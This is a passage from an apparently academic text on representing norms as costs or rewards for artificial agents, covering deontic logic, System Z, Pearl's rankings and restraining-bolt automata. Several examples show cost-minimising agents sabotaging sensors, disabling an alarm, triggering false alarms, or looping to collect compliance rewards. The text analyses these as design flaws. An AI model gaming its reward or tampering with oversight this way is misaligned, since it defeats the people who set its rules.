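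Only the second explanation involves a change in what parents thought they were allowed to do. The first is consistent with parents who minimise cost and have learned something new, and Gneezy and Rustichini write that their data cannot refute either explanation. No centre charged the same 10 shekels and called it a fee, so the experiment did not isolate the difference between Mill Street and Bridge Street.

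There are also doubts about the data. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, objected that nobody had tried to check the accuracy of the research assistants' records. An earlier draft of *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) includes a seventh centre with a fine, where lateness hardly changed (6.25 a week before the fine and 6.3 during it). The published article omits this centre, and according to a footnote, the records of two centres were incomplete. Including the seventh centre gives averages of about 7.8 before the fine and 14.9 during it, so the main result does not depend on the omission.

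Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with changes that Rubinstein had suggested. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and rose further once the fine ended. Other settings have given the opposite result. In an online survey based on the same story, respondents said a fine would make them late less often, and returned to their earlier answers when it was removed. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at leisure centres in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced a fine.

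The French fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, which makes it look more like a price than the flat fine in Haifa did. But the town had also consulted parents, justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, and could exclude children in extreme cases. Any of these differences might explain the result. Together, the studies show that a small fine can increase the behaviour it punishes, but not that fines usually do.

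### One schedule, three norms

A schedule of charges can fit more than two norms. Suppose a library's borrowers face a cost of 0 for returning a book on time, 10 for returning it late and paying the late charge, and 40 for returning it late and refusing to pay. The library might have any of three rules in mind:

| Rule | On time | Late, pays | Late, refuses to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on time or pay, as you like | Allowed | Allowed | Violation |
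| Return on time; payment makes good a breach | Fulfilled | Violated, made good | Violated, not made good |
| Return on time; if you do not, you ought to pay | Fulfilled | Violated, second duty kept | Both duties violated |
| **Cost under every rule** | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Under the free choice, a borrower who keeps the book for another week and pays has done nothing wrong, and the 10 is an expense like the taxi fare.

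The second rule is a duty with a compensation. Guido Governatori, a computer scientist who works on legal reasoning, represents such rules with the operator ⊗. "Return ⊗ pay" means that the borrower ought to return the book on time and, failing that, ought to pay, which compensates for the failure. The law of torts, which deals with harm to other people, has a similar structure. Hart notes that its main aim is to compensate those who suffer harm, yet lawyers still call the harmful conduct a "breach of duty", so it is not permitted even to someone who can pay for the damage.

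Under the third rule, a contrary-to-duty obligation, the borrower should pay after a late return, but paying does not undo the breach. The library may still want an apology, or count the lateness against the borrower later. Likewise, in Chisholm's example, keeping quiet does not make up for failing to help the neighbours.

The costs 0, 10 and 40 lead to the same choices under all three rules.

Traffic law in Queensland, Australia, records a speeding breach separately from the fine. A driver who pays the fine still receives demerit points, and 12 points within three years can lead to a suspended licence. In July 2022 the state raised speeding fines generally. For drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the fine rose from A$183 to A$431 and the demerit points from one to three. Points in the other bands stayed the same. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, compared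 drivers whom fixed cameras caught just before and just after the change. In the band where demerit points rose, the share who reoffended within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 34.8%. They found no comparable fall where only the fine rose.

This is not evidence that drivers care about a breach as such. Points bring a driver closer to suspension, which is itself a cost, so a cost-minimising agent whose state included its points would also slow down. The fine also rose by more in that band than in the two bands on either side. But no cost function could include the points unless someone had first decided which acts were violations and kept a record of them.

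### Whether behaviour is all that matters

As long as the charges stay fixed and the warden catches everyone, the driver does the same thing on both streets, whether the 50 is a fine or a fee, and one cost function can represent both in the optimum sense. A designer who cares only about behaviour may then argue that the verdicts do not matter.

Suppose the council suspends the charges on both streets for a month while it replaces its payment system. Parking now costs nothing, so a driver who minimises payments parks on both streets, even on ordinary days. The council intended this on Bridge Street, but parking on Mill Street is still prohibited, so the driver now breaks the rule there more often than before.

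Imperfect enforcement has a similar effect. *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (2023) describes large cities with far more traffic offences than officials can handle, so officials pursue few of the minor cases and many offenders ignore the fine. If the council collects only one Mill Street fine in ten, the expected cost of parking is 5, and the driver parks whenever avoiding the walk is worth more than that. The council could raise the fine to 500, or install bollards to make parking impossible.

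The designer of an artificial agent can also attach the cost of 50 to the act of parking, whether or not anyone collects the fine. The agent then behaves as if enforcement were perfect, even while the fine is suspended. On Bridge Street, the cost should instead follow the fee and fall to zero when the council waives it. The two cost functions now differ, and the agent behaves correctly on both streets. But to write them, the designer had to know which charge was a fine, and could not have learned that from the original costs.

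To report violations, an agent needs the verdict itself. If an employer asks for a list of the week's parking violations, a log with two charges of 50 does not contain the answer. The agent needs a norm base or a separate record of violations. It also needs a reason to report truthfully, and a charge for each recorded violation gives it a reason not to. In Queensland, the registered owner is liable for a camera offence unless the owner names another driver. Gauriot and Wisniewska studied mobile cameras, which may photograph a car from behind and so make the driver harder to identify. In the band where points rose, their month-by-month estimates show owners naming someone else 30 to 60% more often after the change. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reoffending, because their main estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.112) and their data cannot separate honest nominations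 from false ones. The pattern is still what one would expect if some owners used the nomination form to reduce their own penalties, although a false declaration is a crime.

Some agents can also alter the sanction. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, another chapter of the same book, Hart considers a gunman who threatens to shoot someone unless that person hands over money. A victim who disarms the gunman no longer has any reason to pay. A driver who disables the camera on Mill Street has also removed a threat, but parking there is still forbidden. If the agent's cost comes from the fine, disabling the camera avoids it as well as obeying the rule does, and is the better option whenever walking has a higher cost than the sabotage. A designer can add a penalty for sabotage, but the agent then has the same reason to interfere with whatever detects the sabotage. Attaching the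 cost to parking itself removes this incentive, provided the agent cannot tamper with its own cost signal or with the sensors that locate the car.

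## Duties with exceptions and the rankings that fit them

A designer who attaches a cost to parking on Mill Street must decide what it should be when an ambulance crew parks there to reach a patient. Most rules have exceptions like this. A defeasible obligation holds in general but not in exceptional circumstances. It differs from a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after someone has done something wrong. A cost function can usually make a rule and its exceptions true together, but it often makes other norms true, including some nobody intended.

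### The guard and the alarm

Suppose a night guard must not enter a laboratory, but must enter if the alarm rings. In symbols, these two instructions are O(not enter) and O(enter|alarm).

The best-worlds account, which looks only at the lowest-cost outcomes that satisfy a duty's condition, seems well suited to exceptions, because a duty can disappear when we add a fact to its condition. Prakken and Sergot point out in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* that "promises ought to be kept" does not imply that promises to do immoral things ought to be kept. Some logicians therefore read the best-worlds account as a theory of defeasible duties, but Prakken and Sergot consider this a mistake. The guard's instructions illustrate one problem with this reading.

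| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| No alarm, guard stays out | 0 |
| No alarm, guard enters | x |
| Alarm, guard enters | y |
| Alarm, guard stays out | z |

Any cost function that makes both instructions true also makes O(no alarm) true. Suppose some lowest-cost outcome included the alarm. By O(not enter), the guard would stay out in that outcome. But it would also have the lowest cost among the outcomes with the alarm, so by O(enter|alarm) the guard would enter. The guard cannot do both, so no lowest-cost outcome includes the alarm, and y must be greater than 0.

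If a guard's orders make an exception for when the alarm rings, it doesn't follow that the guard must keep the alarm from ringing. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, calls this mistaken inference the "fallacy of the prohibited exception" and discusses an example from John Horty. In it, people ought not to eat with their fingers, but ought to do so if they are served asparagus. On the best-worlds account, it follows that people ought not to be served asparagus.

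A positive y gives a cost-minimising agent a reason to stop the alarm from ringing. If the alarm rings on one night in ten and y is 50, a guard who always responds correctly has an expected cost of 5 a night from alarms, and would accept any smaller cost to disconnect the alarm. Making y tiny weakens this incentive, but as long as y is positive, the agent will disconnect the alarm if doing so adds no cost. The proof uses only the order of the total costs, so it applies both to costs on whole outcomes and to Markov costs. If the agent cannot influence the alarm, there is no problem in the optimum sense, because the agent will enter when the alarm rings and stay out otherwise.

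### The rules that every ranking obeys

Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, proved a theorem that settles which sets of conditional duties a ranking can hold. Their subject was statements of the form "if A, then normally B", which are true when B holds in all the most normal states that satisfy A. If we replace "most normal" with "lowest-cost", such a statement becomes O(B|A). They showed that the sets of statements that rankings generate are exactly those closed under seven rules. For duties, the rules are:

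1. Logically equivalent conditions give rise to the same duties.
2. Anything that follows logically from a duty is also a duty under the same condition.
3. Under condition A, A itself is obligatory.
4. Two duties under the same condition combine into a duty to fulfil both.
5. A duty that holds under A and also under B holds under "A or B".
6. If B and C are both obligatory under A, then C is obligatory under "A and B".
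7. If C is obligatory under A, and not-B is not obligatory under A, then C is obligatory under "A and B".

With finitely many outcomes, a cost function can therefore make a given set of conditional duties true, and no others, if and only if the set obeys these rules and never makes a contradiction obligatory under a condition that could occur. The second requirement is necessary because every such condition has a lowest-cost outcome, and no contradiction is true in any outcome.

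We can recover the ranking by comparing outcomes two at a time. If v is obligatory under the condition "v or w", then v has the lower cost. If neither is obligatory, they tie. The duties depend only on the order of the costs, so costs of 0, 1 and 2 generate the same duties as costs of 0, 1 and 1,000, although an agent facing uncertain outcomes might act differently under the two sets of costs.

The third rule makes murder obligatory given that Smith commits murder. This sounds absurd, but it only reflects the fact that every outcome in which he does so contains a murder.

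Logicians call the seventh rule rational monotony. Suppose the guard must wear a badge, and nothing requires the weather to be dry. Rational monotony implies that the guard must wear a badge when it rains. Every ranking obeys this rule. Since dry weather is not obligatory, at least one lowest-cost outcome includes rain. Every outcome that has the lowest cost among those with rain therefore also has the lowest cost overall, so the guard wears a badge in it.

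Lehmann and Magidor defend rational monotony by arguing that an agent should not have to withdraw a conclusion after learning a fact it had no reason to rule out. They also show that the other six rules are weak by themselves. A guard who knew only that guards must wear badges could not use those six rules to work out whether to wear one in the rain.

The alarm problem follows from the first five rules, without rational monotony. By the second rule, O(enter|alarm) implies that "no alarm, or the guard enters" is obligatory if the alarm rings. By the second and third rules, the same disjunction is obligatory if the alarm does not ring. The first and fifth rules then make it obligatory unconditionally. Together with O(not enter), this gives O(no alarm). Replacing the costs with an ordering that leaves some outcomes incomparable would not solve the problem, because the first six rules also hold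 for such orderings.

### System Z

A designer usually starts with a short list of norms and not with a complete set of duties. System Z, an algorithm by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, builds a ranking from the list or reports that none exists. An outcome keeps the norm "if A, then B" when A and B both hold, and breaks it when A holds and B fails. When A fails, the outcome does neither. The algorithm works as follows:

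1. Find every norm that some outcome keeps without breaking any norm on the list. Put these norms at level 0 and take them off the list.
2. Repeat this step with the norms that remain, putting them at level 1, then level 2, and so on.
3. If norms remain but none of them passes the test, report that no ranking exists.
4. Otherwise, give an outcome a cost of 0 if it breaks no norm. If it breaks any, its cost is one more than the highest level among them.

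The resulting ranking makes every norm on the list true. For a norm at level i, some outcome satisfies the norm's condition, keeps the norm, and breaks no norm at level i or above, so that outcome costs at most i. Any outcome that breaks the norm costs at least i + 1. Therefore, all the lowest-cost outcomes that satisfy the norm's condition keep the norm.

The algorithm also finds a ranking whenever one exists. Suppose some cost function makes all the norms true. At any stage, take a lowest-cost outcome among those that satisfy the condition of at least one remaining norm. This outcome also has the lowest cost for every remaining condition it satisfies, so it keeps at least one remaining norm and breaks none. That norm can move to the next level, so the algorithm does not get stuck. *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) describes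 the result as the unique Pareto-minimal ranking, meaning that no other ranking that uses whole numbers from 0 upwards and satisfies the list can lower the cost of one outcome without raising that of another.

For the guard, O(not enter) goes to level 0, because staying out when there is no alarm fulfills it and violates no duty. O(enter|alarm) goes to level 1, because any outcome that fulfills it violates O(not enter). Staying out then has cost 0 if there is no alarm and cost 2 if there is one. Entering has cost 1 in both cases, so answering an alarm has the same cost as trespassing.

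Suppose the laboratory also requires a nightly alarm test, which adds O(alarm). The guard could follow these instructions by testing the alarm and then going in, but System Z finds no ranking that fits all three norms, because every outcome breaks at least one of them. O(not enter) and O(enter|alarm) already imply O(no alarm), which conflicts with O(alarm).

System Z can also lose duties that have nothing to do with the exception. If the guard must wear a badge, O(badge) goes to level 0 along with O(not enter). When the alarm rings, entering with a badge and entering without one both have cost 1, because the cost depends only on the highest level of norm that an outcome breaks. The guard therefore has no duty to wear a badge during an alarm. Rational monotony does not restore the duty, because it does not apply to a condition that the ranking already forbids. Lehmann and Magidor acknowledge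 the same limitation in rational closure, their method for extending a list of conditionals.

Other cost functions avoid this loss. A designer could add separate penalties of 1 for entering, 1 for not wearing a badge and 3 for ignoring the alarm. When the alarm rings, entering with a badge costs 1, entering without one costs 2, and staying out costs at least 3. This restores the duty to wear a badge during an alarm, but O(no alarm) is still true.

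### Writing the exception into the rule

A designer can remove O(no alarm) by restating the ban as O(not enter|no alarm). This gives a different set of costs:

| Outcome | General ban (System Z) | Ban with the exception written in |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm, guard stays out | 0 | 0 |
| No alarm, guard enters | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm, guard enters | 1 | 0 |
| Alarm, guard stays out | 2 | 1 |

With the restated ban, answering an alarm costs the same as staying outside on a quiet night, so the agent has no reason to disconnect the alarm. The nightly test is no longer a problem either, and System Z finds a ranking that satisfies the restated ban, the duty to answer the alarm and the duty to test it.

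But the designer now has to write every exception into the ban beforehand. If the guard should also enter during a flood or when someone inside calls for help, the ban becomes O(not enter|no alarm, no flood and no call for help). Missing one exception brings the old problem back. If the designer adds a duty to enter when there is a flood and no alarm, but forgets to change the ban, the norms imply, by the same proof as before, that there ought to be no flood whenever there is no alarm.

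Restating the ban also removes the general rule. O(not enter) is now false, because the guard enters in one of the lowest-cost outcomes. Parent calls this loss the drowning effect and notes that it makes compliance harder to check. An inspector checking whether the guard complied with "do not enter" would find no such duty in the ranking.

Giving an answered alarm a cost of 0 can also create the opposite incentive. Suppose the guard is a robot whose charger is inside the laboratory, and charging lowers its total cost by 0.5. An alarm followed by entry then totals −0.5, compared with 0 for staying outside when there is no alarm and 0.5 for trespassing. If the robot can set off the alarm at a cost below 0.5, it will do so and then enter, because its instructions require entry after an alarm. The designer therefore needs another norm that forbids false alarms.

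### A second ranking for what is normal

An alarm makes a night unusual but does not mean that anyone has done wrong. A single ranking can set an outcome apart only by giving it a higher cost. Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, argue that a defeasible deontic logic has to distinguish a duty that another obligation cancels from one that a violation merely overshadows. One reply to the alarm problem therefore adds a second ranking, which orders outcomes by how normal they are.

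*From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl, 1993) proposes separate rankings for beliefs and utilities. On this account, "you ought to do A if C" means that, once you have observed C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. The belief ranking gives each outcome a degree of surprise, with 0 for a serious possibility. The utility ranking uses whole numbers, such as −1 for a very undesirable outcome and 0 for a bearable one. One degree of surprise cancels one degree of badness, so a very undesirable outcome is ignored if it would also be surprising.

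We can apply Pearl's account to the guard, an example Pearl did not discuss. We assign a utility of −1 to trespassing and to ignoring an alarm, and 0 to the other two outcomes. We give an alarm one degree of surprise, treat the guard's entering and staying out as serious possibilities, and assume that neither affects whether an alarm occurs. Leaving everything to chance then ranks at −1, because the guard might trespass.

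- **Staying out** ranks at 0. The only bad outcome left is an ignored alarm, which would be surprising. So the guard ought not to enter.
- **Entering after hearing the alarm** also ranks at 0, whereas leaving entry to chance at that point ranks at −1. So the guard ought to enter if the alarm rings.
- **Silencing the alarm** ranks at −1, because the guard might still trespass. This is no better than leaving everything to chance, so there is no duty to silence the alarm.

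Both instructions are true but O(no alarm) is not, so these duties cannot satisfy all of Lehmann and Magidor's rules. This fits Pearl's view that the account provides counterexamples to most of the principles that deontic and preference logicians have proposed.

The belief ranking can also change what an agent ought to do while the utilities stay fixed. In one of Pearl's examples, a robot finds a room too dark, and another robot tells it to push the light switch up. When the first robot answers that the switch is already up, the second tells it to push the switch down. Both robots still prefer light to darkness, but a switch that is up in a dark room is probably not a normal switch, so pushing it down is now the better option.

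An agent cannot work out what it can influence from two rankings alone. Pearl uses the same method to derive the advice that someone without an umbrella on a cloudy day ought to stop the rain. Pearl's remedy is a causal network, a diagram that shows which variables affect which others and includes the limits of the agent's control. A reinforcement learning agent's transition function contains similar information. An agent with the restated costs and an accurate model of its environment could work out that it should stay out unless it hears the alarm, but it could not do so from the costs alone.

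Pearl meant the account for practical advice about avoiding danger and pursuing safety, and it fits institutional rules less well. If alarms were as common as quiet nights, ignoring an alarm would be a serious possibility, so staying out would also rank at −1. "Do not enter" would then no longer be true, even though nobody had repealed the rule.

Parent's semantics ranks worlds separately by how ideal and how normal they are, and builds each ranking from its own list of conditionals. In the ideality ranking, a world that complies with a more specific duty does not count as violating the general duty it overrides. Answering an alarm is therefore as good as staying outside on a quiet night. The normality ranking needs a different method. Suppose people do not normally eat asparagus, but normally do at a certain restaurant. Someone who orders something else there follows the general expectation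 but departs from the more specific one, which makes the world less normal. Designers who use this approach must specify what is normal as well as what is obligatory.

### Duties that leave options incomparable

Another limitation, separate from exceptions, is that a cost function ranks any two outcomes, even when the norms do not. Suppose someone can visit Ann on time, visit Ann late or visit Bob. Visiting Ann on time is better than visiting her late, but the norms do not rank a visit to Bob against either. If all three options are available, the person may visit Bob or visit Ann on time, but may not visit Ann late. If a cancelled train then makes it impossible to reach Ann on time, the person may visit Ann late or visit Bob, because the norms do not rank one above the other.

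No cost function gives both of these results:

| Cost of visiting Bob | All three options available | Ann on time no longer possible |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Ann on time | Ann on time or Bob (correct) | Must visit Bob (wrong) |
| Same as Ann late | Must visit Ann on time (wrong) | Ann late or Bob (correct) |

The two cases require different costs for visiting Bob, so any single cost gives the wrong result in at least one of them.

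Rational monotony is the rule that fails here. At first, visiting Ann late is forbidden, and visiting her on time is not obligatory. By rational monotony, visiting her late should still be forbidden once visiting her on time is impossible, but the norms then permit it. Lehmann and Magidor credit the logician David Makinson with a three-state model of the same form, which shows that rational monotony does not follow from the other six rules. Prakken and Sergot reject as too strong for duties the assumption behind rational monotony that any two worlds are comparable.

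We also used rational monotony to conclude that the guard must wear a badge in the rain. A logic without this assumption needs another way to determine when an extra fact is irrelevant.

In the optimum sense, the problem is small. An agent that treats visiting Bob and visiting Ann on time as equally good will visit Bob when the train is cancelled, which is allowed. But the cost function wrongly assigns a higher cost to visiting Ann late, which is also permitted. Two cost functions would fix this if we called one visit better than another only when both gave it a lower cost. One function could assign 0 to Ann on time, 1 to Ann late and 2 to Bob, and the other could assign 1, 2 and 0. Both rank Ann on time above Ann late, but they disagree about how Bob compares with either.

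Before adding a second cost function, a designer should find out why the options are incomparable. Calegari and colleagues distinguish cases where the norms include no preference about some feature from cases where they include a preference about every feature but not about combinations of features. They consider the second kind easier to fix, since the designer already knows the individual preferences and only has to specify how they depend on one another.

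### Rules that can defeat other rules

Defeasible deontic logic deals with exceptions without ranking outcomes at all. It is the logic behind the theorem-prover method described earlier. As Neufeld sets it out, a theory in this logic contains facts about the current situation, three types of rule and a priority relation:

- A strict rule has no exceptions. For the guard, one such rule might be that climbing in through the window counts as entering.
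- A defeasible rule supports a conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary. The ban on entering would be a rule of this type.
- A defeater cannot establish anything by itself and only blocks a defeasible rule. A defeater for staff with a pass could lift the ban for them without requiring them to enter.
- The priority relation specifies which rule prevails when two rules conflict.

The prover can establish an obligation if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it loses to a stronger applicable rule supporting it. If the alarm is silent, only the ban applies, so the guard must stay out. If it rings, the ban and the alarm rule both apply, and the guard must enter because the alarm rule has priority. Without that priority, the prover could not establish either duty.

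This system creates no duty to prevent the alarm, because no rule concludes "no alarm". Adding an exception is also easier. If the guard should ignore the alarm during a drill, the designer adds a rule to stay out during drills and ranks it above the alarm rule, without changing the ban or the alarm rule. According to Neufeld, a prover can compute the conclusions in linear time.

The prover's penalties for the guard are 0 for staying out on a quiet night, 1 for trespassing, 0 for answering the alarm and 1 for ignoring it. The restated ban gives the same penalties, but the designer did not have to restate it because the prover applied the exceptions in each state. Somebody still has to think of each exception and decide its priority. An agent trained before the drill rule existed would also have to learn the new penalties.

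### Two speeding parents

Exceptions and violations can look alike, because in both someone does what a rule forbids. Suppose drivers must keep to the speed limit, except that a driver taking a badly injured person to hospital ought to go faster. Any driver who goes over the limit ought to leave a longer gap to the car in front. One parent speeds to hospital with an injured child, another speeds because a football match is about to start, and both leave the longer gap.

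The emergency overrides the first parent's duty to keep to the limit, so that parent owes no fine. The second parent has violated the duty, and leaving a longer gap does not change that. Van der Torre and Tan would describe the duty as cancelled for the first parent and overshadowed for the second.

With the three norms as written, System Z assigns both trips a cost of 1. It puts the limit at level 0 and the other two norms at level 1, and each parent breaks only the limit. If we rewrite the limit as a duty that applies outside emergencies, the hospital trip's cost drops to 0 and the football trip's stays at 1. But then, as with the library's excused late return, the hospital trip's cost no longer shows that a duty was overridden.

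A duty that has been overridden can still matter afterwards. Prakken and Sergot discuss the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, a moral reason that stronger reasons can outweigh. For example, someone may have promised to visit a friend for tea when their own mother falls ill and needs her shopping done. The promise is still a reason to visit the friend, even if helping the mother matters more. The person might reasonably owe the friend a phone call that they wouldn't owe if they had promised nothing. An agent needs a record of the overridden promise to work out that duty.

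In defeasible deontic logic, the designer gives the hospital rule priority over the limit. The prover then cannot establish that the parent going to hospital has a duty to keep to the limit, so it finds no violation. It can establish that duty for the parent going to the match, so it finds a violation there. The rule about the gap does not affect either result because it does not conflict with the limit.

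Some duties that follow a violation conflict with the original duty, and ranking one above the other can then give the wrong answer. Prakken and Sergot give the example of a holiday cottage that must not have a fence. If it does have one, the fence must be white, but a cottage by the sea is allowed a fence. An owner by the sea who builds a fence has done nothing wrong, because the exception applies. An inland owner with a white fence has followed the rule about colour but broken the ban, and still has to pay any fine for breaking it.

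A white fence is still a fence, however, so the colour rule appears to contradict the ban. If a designer gives the colour rule priority, the ban no longer applies once someone builds a fence, so the inland owner has not violated it. Prakken and Sergot criticise earlier proposals for treating violations this way. Governatori's operator ⊗ keeps the ban in force, because "no fence ⊗ white fence" requires a white fence only if the owner has broken the ban. But it also makes the white fence a compensation for the breach, which goes beyond the cottage rules.

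## Duties with triggers, deadlines and memory

The ban on fences applies to an inland cottage every day, but many duties begin with one event and end with another. For example, borrowing a book creates a duty to return it within three weeks. Whether the book is overdue depends on when the loan began, and a Markov cost can take that into account only if the current state includes the start date.

### Triggers and deadlines

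Neufeld and colleagues use three types of obligation from earlier work by Governatori and others. In the table, B triggers the duty, A is what the agent must make true, and D is the deadline.

| Type | Requirement | Library example | Violation condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | A whenever B | Keep quiet when in the reading room | B is true while A is false |
| Maintenance | After B, A at every moment until D | After borrowing a book, keep it dry until you return it | After B, A fails no later than D |
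| Achievement | After B, A at least once before D | After borrowing a book, return it before closing time on the due date | After B, D arrives and A has not yet happened |

Neufeld and colleagues write these violation conditions in a temporal logic for finite histories. The formulas make explicit some details that a rule's wording may leave open. A maintenance obligation still applies when the deadline arrives, whereas an achievement obligation requires A strictly before then. If the deadline never arrives, nobody can violate an achievement obligation, so a borrower who must return a book before another reader requests it can keep it forever if nobody requests it.

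Suppose the state records today's date and where the book is, but not the date of the loan. On 20 March, a borrower who took the book home last week and a borrower who took it home in February are in the same state. A Markov cost function must therefore assign both of them the same cost for keeping it another day, although only the second is late.

### "Always move in the same direction"

The earlier example, always going in the same direction, is an even simpler instruction that depends on the past. In Abel and colleagues' version, the agent can move in four directions on a grid, and the state records only its current cell.

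Suppose the agent may start in any cell, and some Markov cost makes both "always left" and "always up" optimal. Then moving left and moving up are both lowest-cost choices in every cell. Future costs depend only on the cell the agent reaches, so an agent that picks either move in each cell also has the lowest possible total cost. Any Markov cost that makes this zigzag suboptimal must also make at least one of the straight policies suboptimal.

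If the agent always began in the same cell in the middle of the grid, its position would show which way it had been going, so a Markov cost could penalise turning.

More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if we can describe it by listing the acceptable actions in each state and letting the agent choose freely from each list. We can't describe "always move in the same direction" this way, because the acceptable action in one cell depends on the choice made in another.

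Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

A cost on complete outcomes can express the instruction by assigning 0 to every straight path and 1 to all other paths. But standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning require a cost for each step that depends only on the current state and action.

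### Adding an automaton to the state

The usual solution is to add a small memory to the state, in the form of a deterministic finite automaton. This has a finite number of states, some marked as final, and a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input. For the grid, six states are enough: "not yet moved", one for each direction, and "turned". The agent's first move determines the direction, and any later move in a different direction takes the automaton to "turned".

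A designer can now assign a cost of 1 to any move that takes the automaton to "turned" and 0 to every other move. Every straight path then has a total cost of 0, and every path with a turn has a higher total. The cost of a move depends only on the agent's cell, the automaton's state and the agent's action, so it is a Markov cost on pairs of cell and state. No Markov cost on the cells alone would work.

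De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, apply the same idea to any number of temporal formulas. The construction has six steps:

1. Write each rule as a temporal formula about features of the environment, such as whether a book is on loan.
2. Convert each formula into an automaton that is in a final state exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula.
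3. Replace each environment state s with a combined state (q₁, …, qₙ, s), where qᵢ is the current state of automaton i.
4. After each action, let the environment change with the same probabilities as before, and let each automaton follow its own rule.
5. Add a reward rᵢ to the agent's ordinary reward whenever automaton i enters or stays in a final state.
6. Train the agent on the combined states with an ordinary algorithm.

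An optimal policy for the combined states gives an optimal policy for the original problem, where rewards depended on the history. Neufeld and colleagues also let the automata respond to the agent's actions, because norms often forbid an action regardless of which state it leads to.

The agent has to observe the automata's states as well as the rewards, because otherwise it could not act differently at different stages of a task. For example, a borrower who cannot remember whether a book is due today or next week will not learn much from occasional late fees.

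De Giacomo and colleagues wanted their method to work even when an agent cannot observe everything the rules mention. In one of their examples, a robot serving at a party must give each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The guests' ages are inputs to the automaton, but the robot sees only the automaton's current state. De Giacomo and colleagues offer a proof that an agent can learn an optimal policy from its own observations and these automaton states. One step of the proof holds only if the hidden features add no information about what will happen next. If the guests changed from one party to the next, the robot could not tell in advance who was allowed wine.

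De Giacomo and colleagues also tried the method on the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The rule was to clear the columns of bricks from left to right, although the agents could see only the paddle and the ball. One agent could only move the paddle, and another could also fire at the bricks. Both learned to follow the rule from the same formula, though their policies differed. The experiment shows that such agents can learn a rule about order, but it does not show how quickly they learn it, because the researchers chose time limits long enough for the agents to find a compliant policy.

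Each extra norm multiplies the number of combined states. If the environment has |S| states and the automata have n₁, …, n_N states, there are

|S| · n₁ · n₂ · … · n_N

combinations. Suppose an automaton counts the days of a three-week loan. It needs 22 states, one for a book on the library's shelf and one for each of the 21 days. Three books with separate loans need 22³ = 10,648 combinations, and the environment's own states multiply that number again.

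A single complicated norm can also be a problem, because its automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of its formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan argue in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning) that this seldom matters for norms, because the growth comes from the number and nesting of temporal operators, and most norms use few. A program can also leave out the many combinations that are impossible in practice.

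### Rewards for compliance and the merchant who waits

De Giacomo and colleagues' "restraining bolt", named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, is a set of temporal formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives for satisfying it. The method works well for tasks such as clearing bricks in order, but Neufeld and colleagues found that it can go wrong with conditional norms.

A conditional norm is satisfied whenever its condition is false. For example, someone who never enters the reading room complies with the rule about keeping quiet there. An agent rewarded for every step in which it complies is therefore also rewarded when the norm does not apply, so it can increase its total reward by making the episode last longer. In experiments, agents got stuck in cycles for this reason.

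The experiments used the game with bandits described earlier. A merchant travels from home to a market, gathering wood from trees and ore from rocks. The merchant earns points for gathering resources and for unloading them at the market, and loses points for unloading them anywhere else. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, negotiate by giving up the goods, or try to escape, which always fails in the experiments.

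To show how the rewards go wrong, Neufeld and colleagues use a smaller map with one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. Gathering a resource earns 50 points and unloading it at the market earns 100. The only norm forbids taking wood from the tree, and the merchant receives r points for each step of compliance. Starting from the dangerous area, the merchant has at least three options:

| Policy | Value from the task | Value from the norm |
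|---|---|---|
| Obey: take only the ore to market | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Disobey: take ore and wood to market | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Wait: keep trying to escape, 15 times | −50γ¹⁵ | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) |

The last row includes a loss of 50 points when the merchant has taken the maximum damage.

For obedience to be better than disobedience, the lost reward rγ⁴ must exceed the value of the wood, 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives

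r > 50 + 100γ⁶.

For obedience to be better than waiting, the five extra rewards for waiting must be worth less than the task:

r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵.

With γ = 0.9, the first condition requires r to be above 103.14 and the second requires it to be below 59.99, so no reward satisfies both. At r = 110, for example, obeying is worth about 792 points, disobeying 787 and waiting 863, so the merchant would leave the tree alone and never reach the market.

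A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the main task. The result also depends on how much the merchant loses by taking the wood. The calculation above removes the reward only for one step. Under the original construction, the formula "the merchant never takes wood" would stay false after a violation, so the merchant would also lose the rewards for the five remaining steps. The lower limit would fall to about 22, and a reward of 40 would make obedience the best of the three policies. This works only because waiting ends after 15 attempts. If the merchant could wait forever, the upper limit would be about 21.6, and again no reward would work.

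De Giacomo and colleagues also allow formulas that refer to the end of an episode, so a designer could reward the merchant once, at the end, for a journey without violations. The merchant would then gain nothing by waiting. However, a merchant who took wood from one tree would lose the whole reward and have no reason to leave the next tree alone.

### Penalties for violations

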